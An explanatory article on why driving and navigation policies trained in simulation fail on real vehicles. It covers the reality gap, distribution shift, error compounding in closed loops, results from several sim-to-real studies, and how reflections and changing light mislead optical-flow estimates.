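# Why driving models trained in simulation fail on real surfaces and in real light, and what retraining on real data repairs

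## What is a simulation-trained driving model, and what does it mean for it to fail in the real world?

A simulation-trained driving model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that learns to steer a vehicle in a virtual world and then steers a real one. The vehicle may be a car, a delivery robot on a pavement or a drone. The core of the program is its policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into steering and speed commands, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. Some policies work quite well on a real vehicle, but others steer into walls, brake for no reason or stop halfway, even though their code has not changed.

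Suppose a firm wants a knee-high robot to carry parcels along an office corridor. Its engineers build a simulated corridor with white walls, doors, a row of ceiling lamps and a matte grey floor, which looks equally bright from every direction. The robot practises in the simulator for the equivalent of several months, until it reaches the far door on nearly every run. The engineers then copy the trained model to the real robot and place it on freshly polished linoleum. The floor reflects the lamps, so the camera shows a second row of lights that appears to be below the floor and shifts as the robot moves. The robot slows, steers away from the lights and scrapes along the wall until someone picks it up.

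Although the robot is invented, the problem of missing reflections is real. *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* (2012) describes a simulated world of two rooms joined by a small corridor, and reports that the simulator could not properly reproduce reflections from the real floor. Rendering has improved a great deal since. In their broad survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point to simulators that trace rays of light and model shadows and materials realistically. They add that many platforms built for speed still use an idealised camera, without lens flare or the distortion of a rolling shutter (a sensor that reads out its picture line by line).

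### Why train in a simulator at all

A driving model needs a lot of practice before it drives well, and a simulator can simply be reset after a crash. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) explains that real driving data are also slow and expensive to collect. They contain few of the rare, dangerous moments that matter most, which a simulator can stage on demand and replay. A simulator also labels every picture with the exact distance to each surface and the outline of each object, which people must estimate or annotate in real recordings. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) sets out this contrast in detail. Modern simulators also provide far more practice by running thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

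The difficulty of road testing is also a reason to use simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They note that, with road tests alone, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

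A policy trained in simulation also learns the simulator's mistakes. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting these inaccuracies. In the matte corridor, a rule such as "anything bright and low in the picture is an obstacle" might work perfectly, so training would never penalize it.

Two ways of training dominate. In imitation learning the policy copies a driver, who may be a person or another program. Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, used a program with access to the exact map and the car's exact position, and recorded 28 hours of its driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. Each record holds an observation *o*, a navigation command *c* (left, straight or right) and the driver's action *a*. Training then searches for the network parameters θ that bring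 the network's actions closest to the driver's:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f(o_i, c_i, \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the network and ℓ is the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. Müller and colleagues also disturbed the controls in about a fifth of the data so that it included recoveries from errors as well as faultless driving.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trying actions rather than by copying a driver. It receives a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for collisions, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward it expects, usually counting later rewards slightly less than early ones. Because the policy learns from its own crashes, most of this work happens in simulation. In *UrbanVerse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a pavement robot this way, giving it colour images and the relative position of its goal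 as inputs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that imitation remains the main source of supervision for cars that learn the whole task in one network.

### From the picture to the motors

An end-to-end policy maps the camera image directly to driving commands. Its first layers, called the encoder, turn the image into internal features, and the remaining layers turn those features into a steering angle and a speed. The encoder learns whichever features help during training, without an engineer choosing them. In the corridor, it could learn to use the line where the floor meets the wall, or just as well the row of ceiling lamps, which happens to point at the far door.

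The alternative is to estimate an intermediate quantity first and have the policy act on that. This quantity may be depth (the distance to each visible point), a segmentation (a label such as "road" for each pixel) or optical flow (the displacement of each image point between one frame and the next). In the system Müller and colleagues built, one network marked every pixel as road or not road, the policy turned this map into two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead, and a conventional controller steered towards them. The map discards texture, lighting and weather, so simulated and real roads differ much less in the map than in the raw pictures. Using a policy trained purely in simulation, a one-fifth-scale truck drove on clear, wet and snowy roads on two continents.

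Real data played a part in that success. The segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. The policy was trained only in the simulator, using that network's imperfect output rather than perfect labels.

Using an intermediate quantity, such as depth or optical flow, also shifts the difficulty more than it removes it. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth usually leaves a smaller gap between simulation and reality than colour images do. But *Physical AI* points out that real depth sensors drop out on shiny surfaces, so the polished floor may leave a hole in the depth data that engineers chose as the safer input. A robot that steers by optical flow has a different problem there, because a reflection moves across the image differently from the floor itself.

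The scrape along the wall could therefore start at any of several points:

- **Camera.** Glare from the floor may wash out the edge between floor and wall before any software runs.
- **Perception.** The picture may be good and the estimate wrong, for instance when the network takes a mirrored lamp for an object or a hole.
- **Policy.** The estimate may be right, but for a situation that never came up in training, and the policy's command there is little better than a guess.
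- **Motors.** The command may be right and the motion wrong. Most simulators treat a motor as if it obeyed instantly, whereas a real one lags, ignores very small commands and weakens as the battery drains. Wheels also grip polish less well than simulated linoleum.

All of these look the same from the outside. Engineers can't tell them apart with only a log of successes and failures, so they need a record of what the policy commanded and what the vehicle then did.

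*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) compares mirrors with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 50 to 87.5% of the failures that occurred only with the mirror, the robot touched neither mirror nor panel, so collision cannot explain those failures. The reflection in the camera image probably caused them.

Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, watched a fault travel down the whole chain. Their four-legged robot searched a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a printer. In two trials its depth camera did not register the glass wall of an office. The policy picked a goal inside the office, the path planner drew a route through the glass, the robot's own collision detection did not react, and an operator stopped the machine before it reached the wall. Policy and planner both did their job, on a false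 map. (This policy had been benchmarked in simulation, not trained there, so the case shows how a sensing fault spreads and says nothing about simulated training.)

### The reality gap and distribution shift

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator produces and what the real sensors, vehicle and surroundings produce. For the sensors, Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

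where *s* is a state of the world (the robot here, the lamps there), *O* gives the pictures that the camera would deliver in that state, and *D* measures how much two sets of pictures differ. In plain words: put the robot at the same spot in both corridors, compare the pictures, and average over the spots that occur in reality. A second formula does the same for how the vehicle moves.

Distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in how often each kind of input or outcome occurs. Let *x* be an input, *y* the right response to it, and ℓ the loss when the policy π answers π(*x*). There are then two expected losses:

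$$L_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{sim}}}\big[\ell(\pi(x),y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{real}}}\big[\ell(\pi(x),y)\big]$$

Training lowers the expected error in simulation, but the people in the corridor are affected by the expected error in the real world. A low error in simulation doesn't guarantee a low error in the real world unless the two distributions are close. Since *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), the distributions can differ in *p*(*x*), in *p*(*y* | *x*), or in both.

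The inputs may shift while the right response to each stays as it was. Say that the simulated corridor has a window, and that sunlight puts a bright patch on the floor in 1% of frames. The right response is to drive on. The policy has had little practice with such frames and gets half of them wrong, against 1% of all others. Its expected error rate in the simulator is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.5%, which looks excellent. In the real corridor 40% of frames have bright patches, and the same policy, no worse on any single kind of frame, now errs in 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 21% of them. (The figures are made up; the arithmetic is general.)

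The right response to a similar picture may also change between simulation and the real world. Suppose the only bright rectangle the simulator ever placed low in the picture was a white carton, which the robot had to steer around. On the polished floor, a nearly identical rectangle is the reflection of a lamp, and the robot should drive straight over it. More practice with cartons would only reinforce the error. The right response can also change with the vehicle, since a robot carrying a heavy load should brake earlier for the same picture at the same speed.

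Distribution shift and the reality gap overlap, but Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish them. Distribution shift can occur without a reality gap if a simulator reproduces the corridor perfectly by day but leaves the robot unprepared for the night, when half the lamps are off. The polished floor involves both, because the simulator cannot render it and so the robot never sees it in training.

### What counts as failure, and how to test for it

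Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained model in the real world without training it on any real data from the task. The natural measure of its failure is the performance gap, which Aljalbout and colleagues define as the difference between a policy's expected scores in simulation and in reality. They distinguish this from the reality gap, the mismatch between simulation and reality, because a policy that doesn't depend on the mismatched features can do well in both.

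Liu and colleagues tested policies zero-shot on a wheeled delivery robot, with three runs on each of 16 real street routes averaging about 25 metres. A policy trained in scenes modelled on videos of real cities reached its goal in 77.1% of runs. One trained by the same method in scenes laid out by fixed rules did so in 18.8%. The better policy had scored only 41.9% in simulation, on test scenes that artists had designed to include hard cases. The measured gap between simulated and real performance therefore depends on which tests are compared.

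The same caution applies to the results from the building with the glass wall. Chua and colleagues report a success rate of 0.455 over 66 real trials, against 0.539 in simulation. But the simulated figure comes from other buildings and fewer kinds of object, and with 66 trials chance alone typically moves the result by about six percentage points. Only two of the 36 failures happened at the glass, though those two were the dangerous ones. Of the other failed trials, 15 ended at the wrong object, 14 ran out of time and 5 entered a forbidden area.

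When zero-shot transfer falls short, the usual next step is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished model on new data, here mostly real recordings. "Retraining" includes fine-tuning as well as training from scratch on a new mixture of data. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the training data matter, not just the network's design. When one driving network design was trained in CARLA, it reacted 1.5 to 4.9 times more strongly to darkened and compressed frames than when the same design was trained on real data.

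That comparison was an open-loop test, in which the tester compares a model's outputs on recorded driving without letting it drive. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses, they cannot measure how errors accumulate or how well the model recovers. A two-degree heading error looks trivial in a single frame, but if uncorrected, it carries the delivery robot 3.5 centimetres sideways for every metre forward. With 70 centimetres to spare, the robot hits the wall after 20 metres. On the way, its camera captures images that a recording from the middle of the corridor does not contain.

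In a closed-loop test the model drives, so its actions determine what it sees next. Some tests are hybrids, such as the one in *DriveE2E* (2025), where the tested car drives through simulated images while the other vehicles repeat recorded paths and do not react to it.

Closed-loop tests can take place on a real floor or in a simulator, but the reality gap can make simulator results misleading. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A simulator that is harder to drive in than reality raises false alarms, so engineers waste effort on faults that no real vehicle would show, while one that is easier gives false confidence. For example, the parcel robot could complete ten thousand closed-loop runs in its simulated corridor without encountering a lamp's reflection, because the simulated floor is matte.

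## How does the difference between simulated and real sensor data turn into driving errors?

A difference between simulated and real images affects driving only when the policy's command depends on it. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulation and mark four visible differences: the general look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and how a road user is drawn. They add that the effect of any of these on driving needs separate investigation. They also divide a driving test into six components, each of which may be simulated or real: the scenario (road and weather), the other road users, perception, localisation (the vehicle's estimate of its own position), actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Only perception concerns the sensors directly, but the camera moves with the vehicle, so an error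 in any other component soon changes the image too.

### Where the simulated drive and the real one part ways

A simulator draws a surface from a description of its shape, material and lighting, and engineers often simplify the material and lighting. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) built a virtual copy of a small indoor track by importing a high-resolution photograph of the real one. This reproduces the shapes and colours correctly, but it also fixes the lighting as it was when the photograph was taken. A highlight becomes a pale patch that stays in place on the virtual floor as the car moves, whereas on the real floor it would move with the camera. A shadow likewise remains after the object that cast it has gone.

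Even a perfect rendering of a scene leaves out the camera's effects on the image. When the parcel robot turns towards a window, automatic exposure darkens the whole frame, and the line between floor and wall may fade. In dim light, the sensor adds noise and the longer exposure blurs the image. A wide-angle lens makes a straight skirting board look curved, while an idealised camera would show it as straight. Compressing the image for transmission leaves blocky edges.

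Stocco and colleagues measured how some of these disturbances affect driving, using a one-sixteenth-scale car on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They matched the virtual camera to the real one in field of view, height and frame rate. They trained two versions of each of three lane-keeping network designs, one on 30 hand-driven laps in the simulator and the other on 30 real laps. Each network drove in the environment it had trained in, and all six completed 50 laps in a row without leaving the track. The researchers then applied 19 digital filters to the live images, each at five strengths, and had every network drive one lap per setting. The table shows the total number of laps, across the three designs, in which the car left the track and did not get back.

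| Disturbance | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 21 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Blur | 36 of 75 | 57 of 75 |
| Noise | 39 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Fog, frost, snow, rain | 50 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Compression and other loss of resolution | 6 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

The physical car did far worse than the simulated one with changed light and with blur, and about the same with everything else. On a severity scale that also counts how early in the lap a car fails, the score rose by 37%, 29% and 2% for the three designs. Severity was equal in 58% of settings, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. Each setting was tested for only one lap, and the filters only imitate real glare or motion blur. Still, the same disturbances caused more severe failures on the real track overall, even though these cars had learned from real pictures. The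 similar results under compression also seem inconsistent with *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, in which CARLA-trained models overreacted to frames that were both compressed and darkened. Perhaps the darkening caused most of that overreaction.

Vehicle dynamics cause a different kind of error, because even a correct command can lead to the wrong view if the simulated vehicle moves differently from the real one. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, Amano and Azumi (2026) recorded real drives of the WHILL Model CR, a wheelchair-type electric vehicle that steers by turning its two driven wheels at different speeds, and replayed the same commands in their simulator. On a figure-of-eight course, the simulated vehicle strayed from the real path by 0.853 metres (root mean square). They then tuned 13 parameters, including sideways damping, forward slip and the position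 of the centre of mass, on four other manoeuvres, and the error on the figure of eight fell to 0.111 metres.

The errors in speed were small before tuning and barely changed after it. The untuned simulator got sideways slip and its effect on turning wrong. In a plain turn, its heading was off by 0.615 radians, or about 35 degrees, compared with less than 4 degrees after tuning. A policy trained in the untuned version would have learned that a turn ends with a view of the open corridor, when the same turn leaves the real vehicle facing a wall. The true error may be larger, because the "real" path came from wheel odometry, which counts wheel rotations and cannot measure a slide directly.

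Delay makes the policy act on an old image. Amano and Azumi's simulator waits for each new frame before the policy decides. On the real vehicle, the policy runs on a fixed timer, ten times a second, and uses the last frame that arrived. In a tenth of a second, the vehicle moves 3 centimetres at the 0.3 metres per second of their real tests, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 1.4 metres. Late corrections also tend to overshoot, because the vehicle is still steering left for an offset it has already removed, and then has to steer right. In Stocco and colleagues' study, the physical car steered at sharper angles and adjusted more often than its virtual twin, and they name the lag between prediction and mechanical response as one possible reason.

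Other people are perhaps the hardest part to simulate. In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) trained a navigation policy for drones and four-legged robots among simulated obstacles that move at random speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second and change direction at least every two seconds. The finished policy reached its goal in 99.8% of runs among 400 fixed obstacles in an area 40 metres square, and in 84.0% when 100 moving obstacles were added. Real pedestrians instead step aside, hesitate, or walk straight on while looking at a phone. If every simulated pedestrian in the office corridor makes way for the parcel robot, the robot learns that a gap will open when it keeps going, and it hits the first person who doesn't make way.

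### Which difference does the most damage?

Xu and colleagues tested the differences one at a time. They ran a policy trained in clean simulation through scenes with moving obstacles, with 10,000 runs per data point. Randomly hiding obstacles from the policy, as a faulty detector would, lowered the success rate by more than 5%. Input noise, delay, and a motor response that differed from training each lowered it by about 1 to 3%. All the differences together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the densest scenes. The delays were short, up to 0.1 seconds for inputs and 0.04 seconds for outputs, based on the researchers' measurements and estimates from their own systems.

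These figures come from simulated versions of real faults. They also leave out the effects of rendering, because the policy receives distances and a list of moving objects rather than images. Perception probably accounts for a larger share when a policy steers by camera images.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) also used a small physical car, fitted with a camera and a depth sensor. They ran matching scenarios in four set-ups: full simulation; the real car on the real floor, with simulated pictures as its input; the real car with real pictures into which the simulator drew selected objects; and full reality. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car 100 times a second to keep the simulated view matched to its real position. Comparing the set-ups separates the effect of simulated pictures from that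 of simulated motion, and the pictures contributed more to the differences in driving. Tests with simulated pictures and real motion still missed failures that occurred in reality, while tests with mixed pictures came closest to reproducing them.

Both results suggest that the driving errors come from perception. But neither result comes from a vehicle at road speed, where tyres slip more and the vehicle travels farther in a tenth of a second. Outside such experiments, the evidence is patchy. Only 61 of the 235 studies mapped by Lambertenghi and colleagues report measurements from more than one of four categories (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Without measurements from at least two, it's difficult to trace a driving error to the difference that caused it.

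### Why a network relies on cues that hold only in the simulator

Whether the parcel robot's encoder settles on the floor line or on the ceiling lamps depends on which of them predicts the right action better in training. Say that the simulated corridor yields 1,000 frames. The floor line indicates the right direction in 950 of them, because a door or a carton hides it in the rest, and the lamps indicate it in all 1,000. A network that follows the lamps has the lower training error, and nothing in the data gives it a reason to prefer the floor line. In the real building, with two lamps broken and a reflected row on the floor, the lamps might be a good guide only half the time, while the floor line would have been nearly as good as before. (The numbers are invented.)

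Simulators are full of such perfect regularities. The same few textures recur, the lamps never flicker, and a wall of one colour has a single pixel value. A policy that depends on these regularities can still drive well in the simulator, so good driving there can't reveal the dependence. A master's thesis from Delft University of Technology gives an extreme example.

Buitenweg (2025), in *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, trained policies in CARLA by reinforcement learning to follow a lane, with steering as the only output and the speed held constant. Each policy then drove in Gym-Duckietown, a much plainer simulator that resembles a table-top town, and finally on a Duckiebot, a small robot car, in the physical version of that town, for ten trials. Some policies had trained under randomly changing weather. Some received a cropped picture with less background. For colour images and the smaller of two network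 sizes, these were the shares of completed laps:

| Training in CARLA | CARLA | Gym-Duckietown | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weather, cropped picture | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Random weather only | 100% | 31% | 40% |
| Cropped picture only | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Neither | 100% | 20% | 0% |

All four policies had a perfect score in CARLA, so that score doesn't show which of them can drive the robot. Changing weather makes colours less useful as cues by breaking their link to the right action, and cropping removes cues in the scenery. The policy with neither measure still relied on these cues, which were useless on the robot. Averaged over all the policies trained in CARLA, scores fell from CARLA to the physical robot by 66 percentage points for colour images, 76 for greyscale and 47.5 for segmentation maps.

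With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The policies with random weather also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain some of their improvement.

The colour policies trained in CARLA averaged about 33% in Gym-Duckietown, another simulator, and 34% on the robot. Much of their failure was therefore due to distribution shift, since CARLA's streets look unlike a toy town, and this changes what the study can show about the reality gap. A colour policy trained in Gym-Duckietown, with both measures, completed 99% of its laps there and all ten on the robot. But training in a simulator that looked like the real track did not guarantee success, since the policy's greyscale counterpart fell from 84% in Gym-Duckietown to 10% on the robot.

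Buitenweg also compared the internal features of the CARLA-trained networks with those of the Duckietown-trained ones. The early layers, which pick out edges and simple shapes, were similar even in networks that failed on the robot. The largest differences were in the final layers, which combine the features into a decision. This fits the example of the lamps and the floor line, since a network can detect both well and still steer by the wrong one.

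Stocco and colleagues saw a related effect when they added one fixed, faint pattern to every frame to push the car left or right. With one network design, the car left the simulated track in 4 of 12 such laps and briefly strayed off it in 4 more, but completed all 12 on the real track. Another design failed every time on both tracks. Their explanation is that pixel values in clean, artificial images are more predictable and so easier to attack. If that is right, the networks trained on those images had learned to depend on fine regularities that noise would hide in a real camera's images.

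### How small errors grow along a drive

A policy makes many decisions in a row, and the number matters. Let *p* be the chance of an error at each step. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance that a drive of *T* steps contains no error at all is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-p)^T$$

At ten decisions per second, a model makes 100 decisions in ten seconds. If errors are independent and each decision has a 1% chance of error, the model completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of ten-second drives without an error. If accuracy drops from 99% to 97%, a small difference in a table of test results, that share falls to about 5%.

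Errors at different steps of a real drive are not independent. Some of this dependence is harmless or even helpful, because the robot often corrects a slight error to the left at the next step, and a drive with several errors can still end well. Errors also cluster, so the robot may cross the carpeted part of the corridor without a mistake and then make thirty on the polished part.

The damaging kind of dependence between errors comes from the closed loop, in which each command changes what the robot sees next. Suppose the robot errs 1% of the time in the middle of the corridor, the only place it has trained for. One wrong command takes it towards the wall, where it sees views that were missing from its training data, and its next command is more likely to be wrong as well. The share of drives with no error is still 37%, because this effect begins only after the first mistake. In the other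 63%, a single mistake becomes a long run of errors that ends at the wall.

A classical result puts a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a policy π that copies an expert π*:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the expected total cost of a drive of *T* steps, and ε is the rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert. The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, each with a probability of at most ε, and can spoil up to *T* steps from then on. If a robot has a 1% chance of erring at each step while on course and never recovers after its first error, the expected number of wrong steps is about 0.5 in a 10-step drive, 2 in a 20-step drive and 37 in a 100-step drive. If the errors were independent, the numbers would be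 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

The conditions matter when one applies this to a real vehicle:

- The cost of any single step lies between 0 and 1.
- ε counts disagreements (or overestimates them) in the situations that the *expert* encounters, not in those into which the copy drives itself.
- The bound is a worst case. There are problems in which the cost really does grow with the square of the length, but many drives are far more forgiving.

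Ross and colleagues also show when the extra cost grows only linearly with *T*. Let ε be the rate of disagreement in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. On a wide, empty road, a good driver undoes a bad steering command within a few steps, so *u* is small. In a corridor with a hand's breadth to spare, one command may be enough to hit the wall, and *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic in *T* again. A low ε under this second definition requires training on the policy's own mistakes. Müller and colleagues used disturbed recordings that included recoveries, which were an easy way to approximate this.

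Both formulas assume that training and driving happen in the same world. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real corridor breaks this assumption even before the policy makes a mistake, because the view from the middle of the corridor already differs from its training images. The reality gap therefore raises ε, and the closed loop multiplies it by the length of the drive. Reinforcement learning helps with the second effect because the policy has practised recovering from its own errors, although only with simulated images and wheels.

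This is also why cars can drive differently even when their steering angles look similar overall. Stocco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their networks' steering angles on the virtual track and on the real one. The cars' positions across the lane differed significantly, though the difference was large for one network design, small for another and negligible for the third. A separate network estimated the real positions from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres. Two cars can steer left and right by the same amounts over a lap and still follow different paths if one steers slightly late.

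A policy trained only in simulation can steer a real vehicle around an obstacle without fine-tuning. Amano and Azumi trained one for a wheelchair-type vehicle for 200,000 steps in a virtual copy of a university corridor, built from plain blocks. Its only input was colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. During training, they varied brightness, contrast and colour, as well as the positions of the vehicle and the box it had to avoid. In the real trials, a cardboard box stood 2 or 3 metres ahead and the goal, a blue square, was at 4.5 metres. The vehicle steered around the box every time, and it began to turn at different points depending on where the box stood, so it was not repeating a memorised manoeuvre.

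Travelling at no more than 0.3 metres per second, the vehicle made over a hundred decisions in each run. If any wrong decision had ended the run, even a 1% error rate would have ruined most runs, so the vehicle must have recovered from its small errors or made very few. It scattered more widely from side to side than in the simulator. Amano and Azumi attribute this partly to lighting and materials, and other deviations to imprecise starting positions. They report neither the number of trials nor a figure for the scatter, so their claim about "every trial" is hard to assess.

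The task also left room for error. The vehicle only had to come within a metre of the goal, so it could drift half a metre to one side and still succeed. The researchers chose that margin because, with a tighter one, the blue square the policy steered towards would have entered the blind spot in front of the vehicle just before arrival. The policy would then have had to finish its approach without seeing the square.

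## Why do reflective surfaces, glass and changing light mislead optical flow?

Optical flow needs only one ordinary camera, which makes it attractive for small robots and drones. As the vehicle moves, near things move across the image faster than far ones, so it can estimate distance from the pattern of motion if it makes several assumptions about light and surfaces. These assumptions hold fairly well in a simulated corridor with matte walls and steady lamps, but polished linoleum, mirrors and glass each break them in a different way.

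### One equation for two unknowns

The classical derivation comes from Horn and Schunck (1981), in *Determining Optical Flow*. Let *I*(*x*, *y*, *t*) be the brightness of the image at the point (*x*, *y*) at time *t*, in grey levels. Between two frames, a scuff mark on the floor moves *u* pixels along *x* and *v* pixels along *y*. The central assumption, brightness constancy, is that the mark stays equally bright as it moves:

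$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0$$

The mark's position also changes with time, so the chain rule splits this into three terms:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{\partial I}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dt} + \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0$$

Here *I*ₓ and *I*ᵧ are the slopes of brightness across the picture, in grey levels per pixel, and *I*ₜ is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel from one frame to the next. Software can compute all three from the images, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

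Suppose that *I*ₓ = 3, *I*ᵧ = 4 and the pixel darkens by 10 grey levels. Then 3*u* + 4*v* = 10. The motions (2, 1) and (−2, 4) both satisfy this equation, as does every other point on the same straight line. All these solutions have the same motion in the direction of the brightness slope, which is 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2 pixels, but the motion at right angles to the slope could have any value. For example, if the camera sees only a short piece of a vertical door frame, sliding that piece up or down changes no pixel.

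Horn and Schunck therefore add a second assumption, that neighbouring points move almost alike. Their method looks for the flow that minimises

$$\iint \Big[(I_x u + I_y v + I_t)^2 + \alpha^2\big(|\nabla u|^2 + |\nabla v|^2\big)\Big]\,dx\,dy$$

The first term penalises any departure from constant brightness, the second penalises abrupt changes in the flow, and α sets the balance between them. One can also divide the image into patches and assume a single motion in each, but Horn, Sander and Yoshitake (2020) point out in *Machine Vision, Lecture 4* that a small patch may be too uniform to show any motion. The assumptions of smooth flow and of a single motion per patch both fail at the outline of a near object, where the flow jumps.

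Current estimators are neural networks that learn to match points between frames. Ge (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of Optical Flow with Varying Lighting Conditions*, notes that most train on rendered scenes, where the software provides the exact flow, and that many also train with random changes in brightness and contrast. These networks do not solve the equation above, so the errors worked out below do not predict their output. But the same ambiguity affects them, and they can resolve it only with what they learned in training.

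### Distance and time to contact

To get from flow to distance, one needs the geometry of the camera. A point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and depth *Z* appears at *x* = *fX*/*Z* and *y* = *fY*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Differentiating with respect to time gives the form that Horn and Fang, in *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*, use:

$$u = \frac{fU - xW}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fV - yW}{Z}$$

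(*U*, *V*, *W*) is the point's velocity relative to the camera. When a camera moves through a static scene without turning, every point has the same relative velocity, so doubling the depth at a given pixel halves the flow. If a camera with *f* = 500 slides sideways at 0.3 metres per second, a wall 2 metres away moves across the image at 75 pixels per second, and a box 1 metre away moves at 150.

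This gives only relative depth. A wall 4 metres away produces the same flow as a box 2 metres away if the robot is moving twice as fast, so the robot needs its speed from another source, such as its wheels, to turn flow into metres. Turning also adds image motion that does not depend on distance, and software has to remove it before estimating depth. Jepson and Heeger, in *Linear Subspace Methods for Recovering Translational Direction*, solve for the direction of travel, then the rotation, then the relative depths.

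Time to contact, the time until the vehicle reaches a surface if its speed stays the same, doesn't require the speed in metres per second. When the robot drives forward, the picture expands from the focus of expansion, the image point towards which the camera is heading. If the robot closes on a surface at speed *w*, a mark at distance *r* from that focus moves outward at a rate *ṙ* = *rw*/*Z*. Hence

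$$\tau = \frac{Z}{w} = \frac{r}{\dot r}$$

A mark 60 pixels from the focus that moves outward at 15 pixels per second is 4 seconds away, whatever its real size. Dividing the width of an object's image by the rate at which it grows also gives the time to contact. In Horn and Fang's example, an image 100 pixels wide grows by only 1 pixel per frame when contact is 100 frames away, so getting the time right to within 10% requires measuring the width to better than a tenth of a pixel.

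The depth formulas describe the motion of surfaces, whereas the brightness equation describes the motion of patterns in the picture. Horn and colleagues call the projected motion of the real scene the *motion field*, and describe optical flow as "what we can sense". The two can differ completely. In Horn and Schunck's example, a smooth, uniform sphere rotates under a fixed lamp. Its surface moves but its shading does not, so the optical flow is zero. Schmid's lecture slides *Optical flow* give the reverse case, in which a moving light shifts the shading on a stationary sphere.

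Researchers disagree on which of these motions "optical flow" should mean. Horn and Schunck define it as the apparent velocity of brightness patterns. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, a test of how well flow estimates withstand damaged images, define it as the true motion of visible surfaces, projected into the image. An estimator that follows a lamp's reflection across the linoleum is correct under the first definition but not the second. Driving depends on the surface's motion rather than the reflection's, because the vehicle can hit only the surface.

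### When the light changes and nothing moves

Suppose the parcel robot is standing still in front of a pale notice on a darker door. The camera lengthens its exposure, and every pixel gains 10 grey levels. At the notice's left edge, brightness rises by 5 grey levels per pixel from left to right. With *I*ₓ = 5, *I*ᵧ = 0 and *I*ₜ = 10, the equation becomes 5*u* + 10 = 0. This gives *u* = −2, or 2 pixels of motion to the left, although nothing has moved.

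The slope at the notice's right edge is −5, so the same calculation gives a motion of 2 pixels to the right. Both edges appear to move outward, so a notice 40 pixels wide seems to grow by 4 pixels in one frame, as it would if it were approaching. The calculated time to contact is 40/4 = 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second, even though the robot is not moving. A dark notice on a pale door would seem to shrink instead, as if it were receding.

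The error is larger where contrast is lower. At a faint edge with a slope of 1 grey level per pixel, the same change in exposure creates 10 pixels of false motion, while at a crisp edge with a slope of 50 it creates a fifth of a pixel. The error stops when the brightness settles. Automatic exposure usually settles within a few frames, but a flickering lamp keeps changing the brightness. On 50-hertz mains, some lamps brighten 100 times a second. A camera that takes 30 short exposures a second records them at a different point in their cycle from one frame to the next, so the recorded picture pulses ten times a second.

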